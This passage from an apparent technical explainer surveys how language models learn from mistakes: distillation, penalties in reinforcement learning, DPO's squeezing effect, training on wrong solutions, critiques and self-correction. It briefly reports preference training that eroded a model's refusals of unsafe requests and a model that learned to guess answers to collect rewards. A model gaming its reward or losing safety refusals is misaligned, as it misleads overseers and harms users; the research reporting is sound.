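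Recent comparisons don't consistently favour training on the student's own text. In *DistillLens* (2026), on-policy methods followed instructions better than off-policy distillation, but they usually trained more slowly because the student had to generate text. The paper's own method also reduced exposure bias, without student-written text, by having the student match the teacher's intermediate processing as well as its final output. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit without having the student make errors during training.

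*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found less of an advantage for on-policy distillation. Carefully tuned off-policy methods recovered the abilities of several expert models in a single student about as well as on-policy distillation did. The paper also cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning matched the experts, and on-policy training had no clear advantage, when teacher and student came from the same base model.

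A likely explanation is that such a student already writes much like its teacher, so it seldom reaches a point that the teacher's text didn't cover. Very accurate imitation can have the same effect. In the 50-step example, reducing the error rate on the expert's situations from 0.001 to 0.00002 lowers the worst case from 2.5 to 0.05, the same limit as when the learner was corrected in its own situations.

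The student's own text can still matter. In the study of forgetting that Lambert describes, training on the model's own outputs better preserved its earlier abilities. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* also cites Wang and colleagues' research on AI agents, in which off-policy training succeeded on single tasks but produced worse results when the researchers combined tasks. But these comparisons provide little evidence about adaptive transfer, because recovering a teacher's abilities differs from solving new types of problems.

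On-policy distillation also needs a teacher that can continue well from the student's errors. Without one, either the student must find its own errors, which raises separate problems, or developers must rely on a score for the finished answer.

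## What changes in a model when its wrong answers are penalised?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each finished answer and gives it a single score. A penalty counts against every token of a wrong answer but doesn't show what the right answer would have been, so what the model writes instead depends largely on what it has already learned.

### Rewards and penalties

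Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the training loss into two parts. If P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, then for each problem:

reward loss = −(sum of P(y | x) over all right answers)

penalty loss = +(sum of P(y | x) over all wrong answers)

Ordinary training reduces the sum of the two, averaged over all the problems. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on each part separately.

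In theory, penalising wrong answers is equivalent to rewarding right ones. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers by 0.1 raises the total for right answers by 0.1. In practice, the model samples only a few answers to each problem, so it matters which ones training acts on.

Suppose a problem has two right solutions, A and B, and the model writes each half the time. Penalising wrong answers changes nothing, because the model never gives one. Rewarding right answers raises the probability of whichever solution the model samples. If it samples A, the probability of A might rise to 0.73, so the next sample will probably be A as well. After many updates, the model may have almost stopped writing B.

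### One penalty, step by step

Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model chose token s and the answer turned out to be wrong, the formulas that Zhu and colleagues derive change the scores as follows:

change for the chosen token s = −step size × P(s) × (1 − P(s))

change for any other token v = +step size × P(v) × P(s)

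For example, a model might be choosing between three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It chooses the first, which is wrong, and the step size is 2.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (chosen, wrong) | 0.5 | −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.318 |
| Second | 0.3 | +2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.3 | 0.425 |
| Third | 0.2 | +2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.2 | 0.256 |

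The last column is each old probability multiplied by e raised to the change in score, then divided by the total of the three products. The products are 0.303, 0.405 and 0.244, and their total is 0.953.

About 69% of the probability that the first token lost went to the second token, which was already more probable than the third. This helps if the second token is right, but if it is another common error and the third is right, the penalty makes that error the model's most probable answer.

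If the model then outputs the second token and training penalises that too, the probabilities become 0.419, 0.262 and 0.320. Both penalties have raised the right token's probability, but the first wrong token is again the most likely. Penalties alone can therefore be a slow way to reach a right answer that the model gives a low probability.

The formula also has little effect on tokens that the model is nearly certain about. Wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar, and a word with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.02 from its score at the same step size. The penalties for an error end once the model no longer makes it.

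### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The models wrote eight answers to each problem. One version of each model learned only from rewards and another only from penalties. Others learned from both, using the standard methods PPO and GRPO.

The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k tries is right. To estimate it for one problem, they sampled n answers, counted the c right ones, and calculated the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a right one:

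pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of eight answers are right, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

Training can improve pass@1 while making pass@k worse. A model that solves each of two problems on a quarter of its tries has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of about 90%. If, after training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other, both figures become 50%.

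The table shows how Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on the MATH test problems, in percent.

| Training | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their usual strength | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

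When the model had one try at each problem, training with penalties alone, and no reward for right answers, produced nearly the whole improvement. Training with rewards alone also helped with one try, but left the model worse than the base model with four or more. On AMC23, another competition test, the reward-only model again did better with one try but fell behind the base model from eight tries. On AIME 2025, it was roughly level with the base model between 16 and 128 tries and behind it at 256. At 256 tries on that test, the penalty-only model solved 53.3% of the problems and the base model 46.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

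On MATH, penalties alone brought Qwen3-4B to 94.0% with one try and 98.0% with 64 tries, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Rewards alone did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the model with its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. With that mode on, the model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% before this training, so the training let it use an ability without thinking mode that it already had with it.

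The results for the 7B model suggest something similar. Given 256 tries, the base model solved as many MATH problems as the penalty-only model, so the penalties mainly raised the frequency of right answers the model could already produce. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than teach it new behaviour. All the training and test problems were mathematical, so the experiment shows success on new instances, the second rung of the ladder, but is weak evidence that penalties teach anything useful in other subjects.

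### Do the results hold for other models?

Zhu and colleagues warn that they worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics. They also warn that performance declined when they trained on penalties alone for hundreds of steps, though adding the weak rewards in the last row of the table prevented this.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved with penalties alone, but less than with penalties and rewards together. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, did not improve steadily with penalties alone and sometimes wrote garbled text. With rewards alone, it learned to guess the final answer without working it out. The third model, already trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, got worse with either penalties or rewards alone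 and improved only with both.

The garbled text results from the way penalties redistribute probability. The worked example had three tokens, all presumably sensible, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands, most of which make no sense at any given point. If training keeps lowering the probability of the most likely tokens and never rewards a good one, more and more probability can shift to nonsensical tokens.

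Tang and colleagues also found that penalty-only training produced the most word sequences that had not appeared in the model's earlier answers, and they interpret this as discovery of new reasoning paths. But a new sequence isn't necessarily a new way to solve a problem, since garbled text would also count as new.

Both teams found it best to combine rewards with stronger penalties. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results with rewards half as strong as penalties, while Zhu and colleagues used rewards a tenth as strong.

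At their usual strength, penalties don't stop models from narrowing their answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a 3B model produced fewer distinct solutions after ordinary training with both rewards and penalties in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of programming problems it could solve in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to 22. Replay, which reuses earlier answers during training, reversed the loss without reducing accuracy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) partly attributes the narrowing to training for too long. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems 20 times over, its accuracy on new problems levelled off early. Further training made it more reliable on the training problems but reduced its range of solutions.

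Ordinary GRPO also ignores some failures. It scores each answer relative to the average for its group, so if all eight answers to a problem are wrong, each scores zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest until it happens to solve them. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes learning from groups with no correct answers by weighting the wrong answers according to the model's confidence.

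### When good answers become less likely too

Penalties can also make the answers that developers want less likely. Researchers first studied this closely in direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that widens the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. The gap can widen even if both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.03, the ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 10, but a probability of 0.47 has moved to other answers that nobody has judged.

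Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that the lost probability can go to the opposite of the preferred answer. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents words internally. In a simplified picture, the model places words on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to move from "Never" towards "No" pushes it towards agreement, and "Yes" lies furthest in that direction.

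The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. The models already refused most of them, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals, and training made one refusal less likely relative to the other. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and the decline generalised, with a similar fall on prompts it had not seen.

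Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers the model represented most differently prevented the drop. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict which pairs would cause the drop, so a near miss, worded much like the preferred answer, can still serve as the rejected one if the model represents the two differently.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identified another cause, which they call the squeezing effect. In DPO, the penalty acts on the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability, which removes the factor P(s) from both formulas above, so even a rare answer can receive a large penalty. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training penalises the third with a step size of 2. Leaving aside the reward for the preferred answer, the probabilities become 0.780, 0.214 and 0.006. If the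 second answer is the right one, it has lost more than a quarter of its probability even though it was not penalised, because the answer that was already most likely gained so much.

A model that learns from its own samples is seldom penalised for rare answers, because it seldom writes them. Training on a fixed set of pairs, however, can keep penalising the same rejected answer no matter how unlikely it has become. This helps explain why running DPO for too long can make even the desired answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy" rejected answers whose penalties remain too large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the effect with a training method that avoids steps in directions where the loss has the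 sharpest curvature.

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can have a similar problem, as *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found for GRPO. The problem is especially serious when wrong attempts contain many good steps. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions using a search engine. As training progressed, more of the failed attempts began with a good search. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts had retrieved the same documents as a successful one, but the penalty still applied to every token the model had written, including the search. This is like a supervisor telling the office trainee that everything they did before deleting the file was wrong, including listing the folder's contents.

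In one run, the probability the model gave to right answers began to fall around step 60, while its scores were still rising. It fell faster after step 120, and the model later began to write nonsense. All four models that Deng and colleagues trained this way collapsed within 300 steps.

Their remedy penalises updates that make part of a successful attempt less likely. With it, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% on seven sets of questions, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO. On the five sets not used in training, the averages were 47.2% and 34.6%. The GRPO scores came from an earlier paper's best result before collapse, so the two training runs did not match exactly. The improvement also shows that protecting good steps helps, not that penalising bad ones does.

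*ResRL* (2026) tries to make the penalty more precise by applying it only to the part of a wrong answer's internal representation that right answers don't share. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) avoids the penalty and instead uses wrong solutions as text to learn from.

### A patch or a principle?

A problem may have millions of possible wrong answers, but the model samples only a few. *ANCORA* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that GRPO concentrates its penalties on those few, so the model learns to avoid the particular outputs it has sampled rather than wrong answers in general.

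The argument is less decisive than it looks, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so changing one affects others. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair also made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely, while unrelated answers barely changed. Training can therefore affect answers it never sampled. Penalties can harm good answers in the same way, so what the model learns may help or harm its answers in new cases.

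Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, looked for this spread directly. They took a fully trained model's answers to new prompts and calculated whether the penalties at each earlier stage of training made those answers more or less likely. In DPO, the penalties did not clearly push the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in training. On requests for help from a different collection, they pushed it away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, the penalties mostly worked against the rewards throughout training, which may have kept the model from settling too soon on one kind of answer.

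So penalties can shape how a model answers prompts it was not trained on. But the new prompts asked for similar kinds of help, and pushing a model towards its final answers does not necessarily improve them. Wang and colleagues improved results on several tasks by varying the strength of the penalties during training, which suggests that a fixed balance between penalties and rewards is not ideal.

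Tang and colleagues come closest to a test in another subject. They trained models on mathematics and also tested them on graduate-level science questions and programming. For all three models, Zhu and colleagues' method, which makes penalties stronger than rewards, scored slightly higher on these two tests, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, than DAPO, a standard method that also uses both rewards and penalties. Tang and colleagues evaluated each model every five steps and reported the version with the best average over all their tests, including these two, so the scores are probably somewhat too high for every method.

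Training with both rewards and penalties sometimes helps in other subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models in four domains and tested each in the other three. The trained models beat the base model in nine of the twelve combinations. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on, while training in the other three domains did little for database queries. The experiment did not separate penalties from rewards, so it can't show which was responsible.

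A learned strategy may also fail to carry over even when the task looks the same. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), a model learned to solve artificial puzzles by working backwards from the result, which is more efficient than guessing all the digits at once. It used this strategy on 85% of puzzles like those in training, but on fewer than half of those in three harder sets with the same format.

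Even a clear improvement on new problems doesn't prove that a model learned from its errors. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a 1.7B model on six mathematics problems with no outside check, rewarding answers according to the model's own confidence. Most of the answers with the highest rewards were wrong, so the training strengthened the model's mistakes on those problems. Yet the model went from wrong to right on both unseen test problems. Two problems are far too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a model can improve after misleading feedback, just by becoming more consistent in what it already tends to answer. To credit penalties with a gain on new problems, researchers need to compare the model with one that gets the same amount of training but whose scores don't depend on whether its answers are right.

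## What does a model gain from studying wrong solutions?

Instead of penalising a wrong solution, developers can train a model to copy it with no label marking it as wrong, to learn from a corrected version, or to write a critique of it. One of the largest reported gains comes from copying, which is surprising because, unlike a correction or critique, it gives the model no information about the mistake.

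### Copying solutions with wrong answers

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer matched the reference answer. They then fine-tuned five open models, of 3 to 32 billion weights, to copy solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or a mixture. They tested the models on mathematics, general reasoning (three broad collections of questions), planning and medicine. The table shows average scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models.

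| Solutions copied | Mathematics | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.95 | 44.49 | 43.03 |
| Right answers | 53.51 | 51.44 | 50.99 |
| Wrong answers | 53.48 | 66.19 | 55.40 |
| Both | 52.66 | 65.60 | 55.17 |

The model learned mathematics equally well from either set, but it scored almost 15 points higher on general reasoning when it had copied wrong answers. The other four models had gaps of 10 to 14 points in the same direction. The general questions come from a new domain, the fourth rung of the ladder, so this looks like far transfer.

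Tian and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may expose a model to more varied reasoning, since solutions can go wrong in many ways. Wrong solutions may also slow overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new cases. In support, the researchers found that loss fell more slowly on wrong solutions. Models trained on them also used words like "wait" and "maybe" more often, and spread their probability over more candidate tokens while reasoning.

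### Were the solutions really wrong?

These models did not learn to avoid errors from the wrong solutions, because fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text it copies, including the mistakes. One wrong solution misreads the scale on a graph of a car journey, taking each line to mean 40 miles instead of 20, and so gets an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The rest of its method is sound, since it divides the total distance by the total time and then checks the calculation. A model could learn that method by copying the solution, but anything it learned about reading scales would be wrong.

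Most of the mathematics solutions marked wrong may have been correct. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort these 3,660 solutions by type of error, and it put 2,599 of them (71%) under "Evaluation System". Gemini's instructions list two marking faults under that heading, an incorrect answer on file and a correct answer that the marking program failed to recognise. If Gemini sorted the solutions accurately, only 1,061 contained real errors, and the experiment mostly compared correct solutions with other correct solutions.

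The two sets may have differed in other ways, and Tian and colleagues do not describe matching them by problem, length or form of answer. Models fail more often on harder problems, so the wrong-answer set probably contained more hard problems, which tend to need longer solutions. The researchers discarded solutions of more than 8,192 tokens, but a set whose solutions averaged 6,000 tokens would still contain twice as much text as one whose solutions averaged 3,000.

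The form of the answers could matter even more. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but only 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10%. The marking program presumably couldn't read most of its answers. On MMLU, the model scored only 42% after copying right solutions to mathematics problems, but 62% after copying wrong ones. Copying right solutions may have led the model to end its answers with a number, as mathematics solutions usually do, when the test required a letter. It seems unlikely that it destroyed so much general knowledge. If the wrong solutions contained more unusual answers, copying them may have instilled the habit of ending with a number less strongly. This is a guess, but it would explain why the gap was large on multiple-choice tests and almost absent in mathematics.

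Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well on general reasoning with the mixture as with wrong answers alone. If right solutions did harm, the model should have scored somewhere between its results with right answers alone and wrong answers alone. This also suggests that the right-answer set lacked something. The wrong-answer set may have supplied harder problems or more varied answers, and the mixture may have contained enough of them.

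Overfitting explains the gap less well. If the model trained on right solutions had fallen behind because it overfitted, its general reasoning should have got worse as training continued. Its average was 48.7% after five passes through the data, 52.7% after ten and 51.4% after twenty, which is at most a small decline after the tenth pass. The model trained to copy wrong answers already averaged 54.3% after five passes and 64.3% after ten. Some overfitting may have happened in the first few passes, but later overfitting can't account for most of the difference.

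Tian and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training on MMLU questions and testing on mathematics. This is a better test of real errors, because Gemini attributed only 23% of these wrong solutions to the marking. The advantage of training on wrong answers shrank to an average of 2.0 points in mathematics and 1.4 in planning and medicine. The two largest models did no better in mathematics when trained on wrong answers than on right ones. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.6 points, but 2.5 of those came from solving four more problems on a 40-problem test.

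The researchers' own training method makes no use of whether an answer is right. It gives each solution a weight that depends on Δ, the amount by which the loss on that solution fell since the previous pass:

weight = α × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)))

The weighting concentrates training on solutions the model is slow to learn. With α = 1 and β = 12, a solution whose loss has not changed gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets 0.23. On the mixed mathematics data, this weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 52.66% to 55.18% in mathematics and from 65.60% to 67.25% on general reasoning. For a smaller model, wrong-answer solutions made up to 75–80% of the most heavily weighted solutions early in training. Difficulty may therefore explain some of the benefit the researchers attribute to errors.

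### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, producing 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The two sets still differed somewhat in difficulty, because problems the model never solved appear only in the wrong set, but many problems probably appeared in both.

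Yu and colleagues did not find the large gap that Tian and colleagues had found. Their Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.6% on MMLU-Pro after copying right answers and 48.7% after copying wrong ones, compared with 32.7% and 53.7% in the earlier study. Copying wrong answers led to broadly similar scores in both studies, so the low score Tian and colleagues found after copying right answers needs explaining. Yu and colleagues also used more solutions and made three passes through the data instead of 20, and any of these differences could be responsible. Even before training, the same model scored 38.2% in one study and 26.6% in the other, which shows how much these scores depend on the testing procedure.

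Under standard training, four models had similar average scores on general questions, science and programming whether they trained on right or wrong answers. The averages differed by at most 1.6 points, and neither kind of answer was consistently better. Both were much better than no training. Qwen2.5-7B's average on these tests rose from 23.7% to 34.7% with right answers and to 34.5% with wrong ones. Training on science questions also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics score from 19.1% to 44.6% with right answers and to 43.7% with wrong ones.

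Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn to organise what they already know into step-by-step solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base originally scored 13.1% on the training problems. After copying only wrong answers to those problems, it scored 34.6%, against 36.4% after copying right ones. If it had memorised the wrong answers, its score should have fallen. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and it improved about as much as when it trained on 3,000 random problems.

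Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from better reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% on four-option science questions, where guessing would score 25%, so part of what it learned may have been to give answers the marking program could read. That applies equally to training on right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

### How wrong can a solution be?

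A solution with a wrong final answer may be almost entirely right. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined 20 solutions with wrong answers by hand and found only minor problems in 13 of them. They also found fundamental flaws in six of 20 solutions with right answers. One of those six counted some choices of school courses twice and reached the right total by chance.

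To test the effect of reasoning that is bad throughout, the researchers had a larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false theorems. They mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer, in different proportions, and trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to copy them. Before training, Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the test problems when given no worked examples. The table shows the best score it reached during each training run.

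| Solutions copied | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Written by people, all correct | 17% |
| Written by the larger model, right answers | 23% |
| Written by the larger model, ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| Right answers, with 25% thoroughly flawed solutions | 18% |
| Right answers, with 50% thoroughly flawed solutions | 14% |
| Right answers, with 75% thoroughly flawed solutions | 12% |
| Thoroughly flawed solutions only | 8% |

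Training on ordinary wrong answers from the larger model led to higher scores than training on correct solutions by people, probably because of how the answers were written. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, the score from training on them rose from 17% to 20%. When the reasoning itself was bad, including more of it in the training data lowered the score, and a model trained only on bad reasoning did worse than before training.

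Correctness also mattered more in Countdown, a stricter task in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Three small models scored 34% to 38% after copying right answers, but only 16% to 21% after copying wrong ones. A long mathematics solution with one bad step can still contain ten good steps for a model to learn from, whereas a Countdown solution has few steps, and they all have to fit together.

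These results suggest that copying wrong solutions helps because parts of them are right. Similarly, a trainee who copies a colleague's notes without knowing that one command in them is dangerous may learn how to plan the job, but is also more likely to use that command.

*Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a benefit from fine-tuning models on both correct and incorrect reasoning, with a marker to show which was which. A model trained this way can associate errors with the "incorrect" marker instead of treating them as normal answers, but the marker doesn't explain what was wrong.

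### Learning from corrections

In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from various models and had GPT-4, a stronger model, find the mistaken step, explain it and correct the solution. Adding these corrections to ordinary fine-tuning improved results on several reasoning tasks. However, each correction also contains a right solution from GPT-4, so measuring what the mistakes add requires a comparison with training on the same number of GPT-4's solutions without the mistakes.

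A model that learns from the correction to one problem may also learn to fix only that problem. To address this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Error-Instruct*, had GPT-4o describe each of a model's errors in a few words, group the descriptions into types, and write new problems and solutions for each type. They then showed the model one new example at a time and tested it on 100 other problems, half of which it had previously got wrong. They kept the 5% of examples that led to the most correct answers.

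They compared this with two earlier methods that create each new problem from a single error. The table shows average scores on six sets of math problems. Each condition that involved training used 1,500 new examples.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathstral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 32.8 | 52.9 |
| Examples from single errors (better of two methods) | 35.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 |
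| Examples from types of error, chosen at random | 35.8 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| Examples from types of error, chosen by trial | 37.1 | 57.7 | 53.9 |

The complete method did best with all three models, but most of its advantage came from how it selected examples. With random selection, grouping errors into types added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Ordinary training problems alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 48.1, so they account for part of that model's gain of nearly 25 points.

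This method uses the model's wrong solutions only to choose what it practises next, much as a teacher might set extra exercises after marking a test. The model never studies the solutions themselves. The researchers describe four of the six test sets as out-of-domain, but all four contain mathematics problems, so the results don't show transfer to another subject.

Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. They trained three small models on a larger model's reasoning about MMLU-Pro questions. In one version of the training data, whenever the larger model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked it to update its reasoning. Training on this version raised the small models' average score from 51.6% to 52.5% when they could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, but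 made no real difference with a limit of 2,048. The test questions were new but came from the same collection, so this is at best a small benefit on the second rung of the ladder.

The small models did worse when the researchers gave the larger model the right answer to every question before it wrote its explanations. An explanation written backwards from the answer may leave out the search a model has to do when it doesn't know the answer.

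### Learning to write critiques

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) took 50,000 questions and answers from a collection based on educational websites and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They trained another model to write the critique when given the question and answer, then tested it on answering new questions.

To check whether critiques were better than more ordinary training material, they trained the same models to copy three kinds of answers. The table shows average scores on six sets of math problems.

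| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Copying the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Copying original answers that GPT-4o judged right | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Copying GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Writing critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The most important comparison is with training on GPT-4o's own answers. Training on critiques did better by 3.5 to 11.8 points, so the benefit doesn't come only from learning from a stronger model. Length doesn't fully explain the benefit either, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2 when Wang and colleagues used only critiques about as long as ordinary answers.

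Copying the original answers made all three models worse, whereas copying wrong answers did not in the study by Yu and colleagues. The original answers came from the web and had been revised by other models. They weren't long step-by-step solutions from a capable teacher, so they may have contained fewer good steps to make up for the errors.

The experiment doesn't show how much the wrong answers contributed. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers right, so more than half of the critiques mainly confirmed that an answer was correct. A version with critiques of right answers only would help separate the effects of right and wrong answers. In a sample of 50 critiques, about 20% contained a mistake, such as overlooking an error or objecting to a correct step.

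The errors also didn't have to be the model's own. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.1 when it learned from critiques of its own solutions and 57.1 when it learned from critiques of the original answers. Wong's students gained an advantage from working with their own errors, but there is no sign of that advantage here.

Wang and colleagues also tested the model on science questions, and its scores rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on one test and from 39.3% to 47.5% on another. But about a third of the training questions came from subjects other than mathematics, including physics and chemistry. The researchers compared these scores with those of other published models, not with models trained to copy answers to the same questions, so we can't tell whether the critiques caused the gains.

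On MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.49 after critique training and 5.41 after the best form of copying. On IF-Eval, which checks whether a response obeys specific requirements, the difference was less than one percentage point under strict marking. The MT-Bench result suggests that critique training helps with more than mathematics, but critiques are mostly explanatory prose, so they may also be better practice for writing helpful replies.

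Writing critiques may have helped Wang and colleagues' model by teaching it which steps a good solution needs. The benefit doesn't seem to come from a habit of checking its own work, because the trained model did worse when it criticised and revised its own answers than when it answered directly.

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on critiques of many different answers to a single problem. This improved results in both mathematics and logic, and worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the models learned more than how to solve that one problem. But the paper describes its logic tests as in-domain, so the gains in logic don't show transfer to a new subject. A single problem also can't teach a model much that is new, and the paper concludes that the training brings out abilities the model already has.

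The clearest evidence of transfer comes from *Critique-Coder* (2025), which added critiques to reinforcement learning on programming tasks. It then tested the model on four kinds of logic problems, including puzzles about working out from clues who lives in which house. The model averaged 6.1 points more than the original, Qwen3-4B, and about 4 points more than a version trained by reinforcement learning without critiques, so the critiques themselves probably helped.

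This result comes from one small model and one family of tests, and critiques of right and wrong programs may not have helped equally. Even so, there is better evidence that critique training transfers beyond the trained subject than there is for copying step-by-step solutions or training on corrections. Copying solutions also transfers, but in the closest comparison it did so about equally well whether the answers were right or wrong. The experiments on corrections either were limited to mathematics and a single collection of questions or did not separate the effect of the mistake from that of the right solution that came with it.

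## Can a model find and fix its own errors?

Even a model trained to write critiques may be poor at revising its own answers. To correct itself, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it, and it may be able to do only some of these. Similarly, an office trainee might notice that a client's file is missing but not know which of twenty commands deleted it, or find the command but not know how to write a safe version.

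*AhaPro* (2026) cites research by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better when they were told where the mistake was. Without that help, they missed some mistakes that they were able to fix.

*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) distinguishes extrinsic feedback, which comes from an outside source such as a tool or document, from intrinsic feedback, which the model generates itself. A failed program test, for example, is extrinsic, so the model doesn't have to notice the error itself. Revision tests all three abilities only when the model gets no extrinsic feedback.

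### Second thoughts

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported that models gave better answers when they used Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. But Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, without outside feedback, models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement over whether models can correct their own errors to differences in method. Some early successes relied on access to the right answers during correction, which a user wouldn't have. The Self-Refine tests used weak prompts for the first answers, which left more room for improvement.

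Revision helps only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × spoiling rate)

Suppose a model revises its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. If 40% of its first answers are right, revision raises accuracy by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 14 percentage points. If 90% are right, revision lowers accuracy by 6 points, because the model has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

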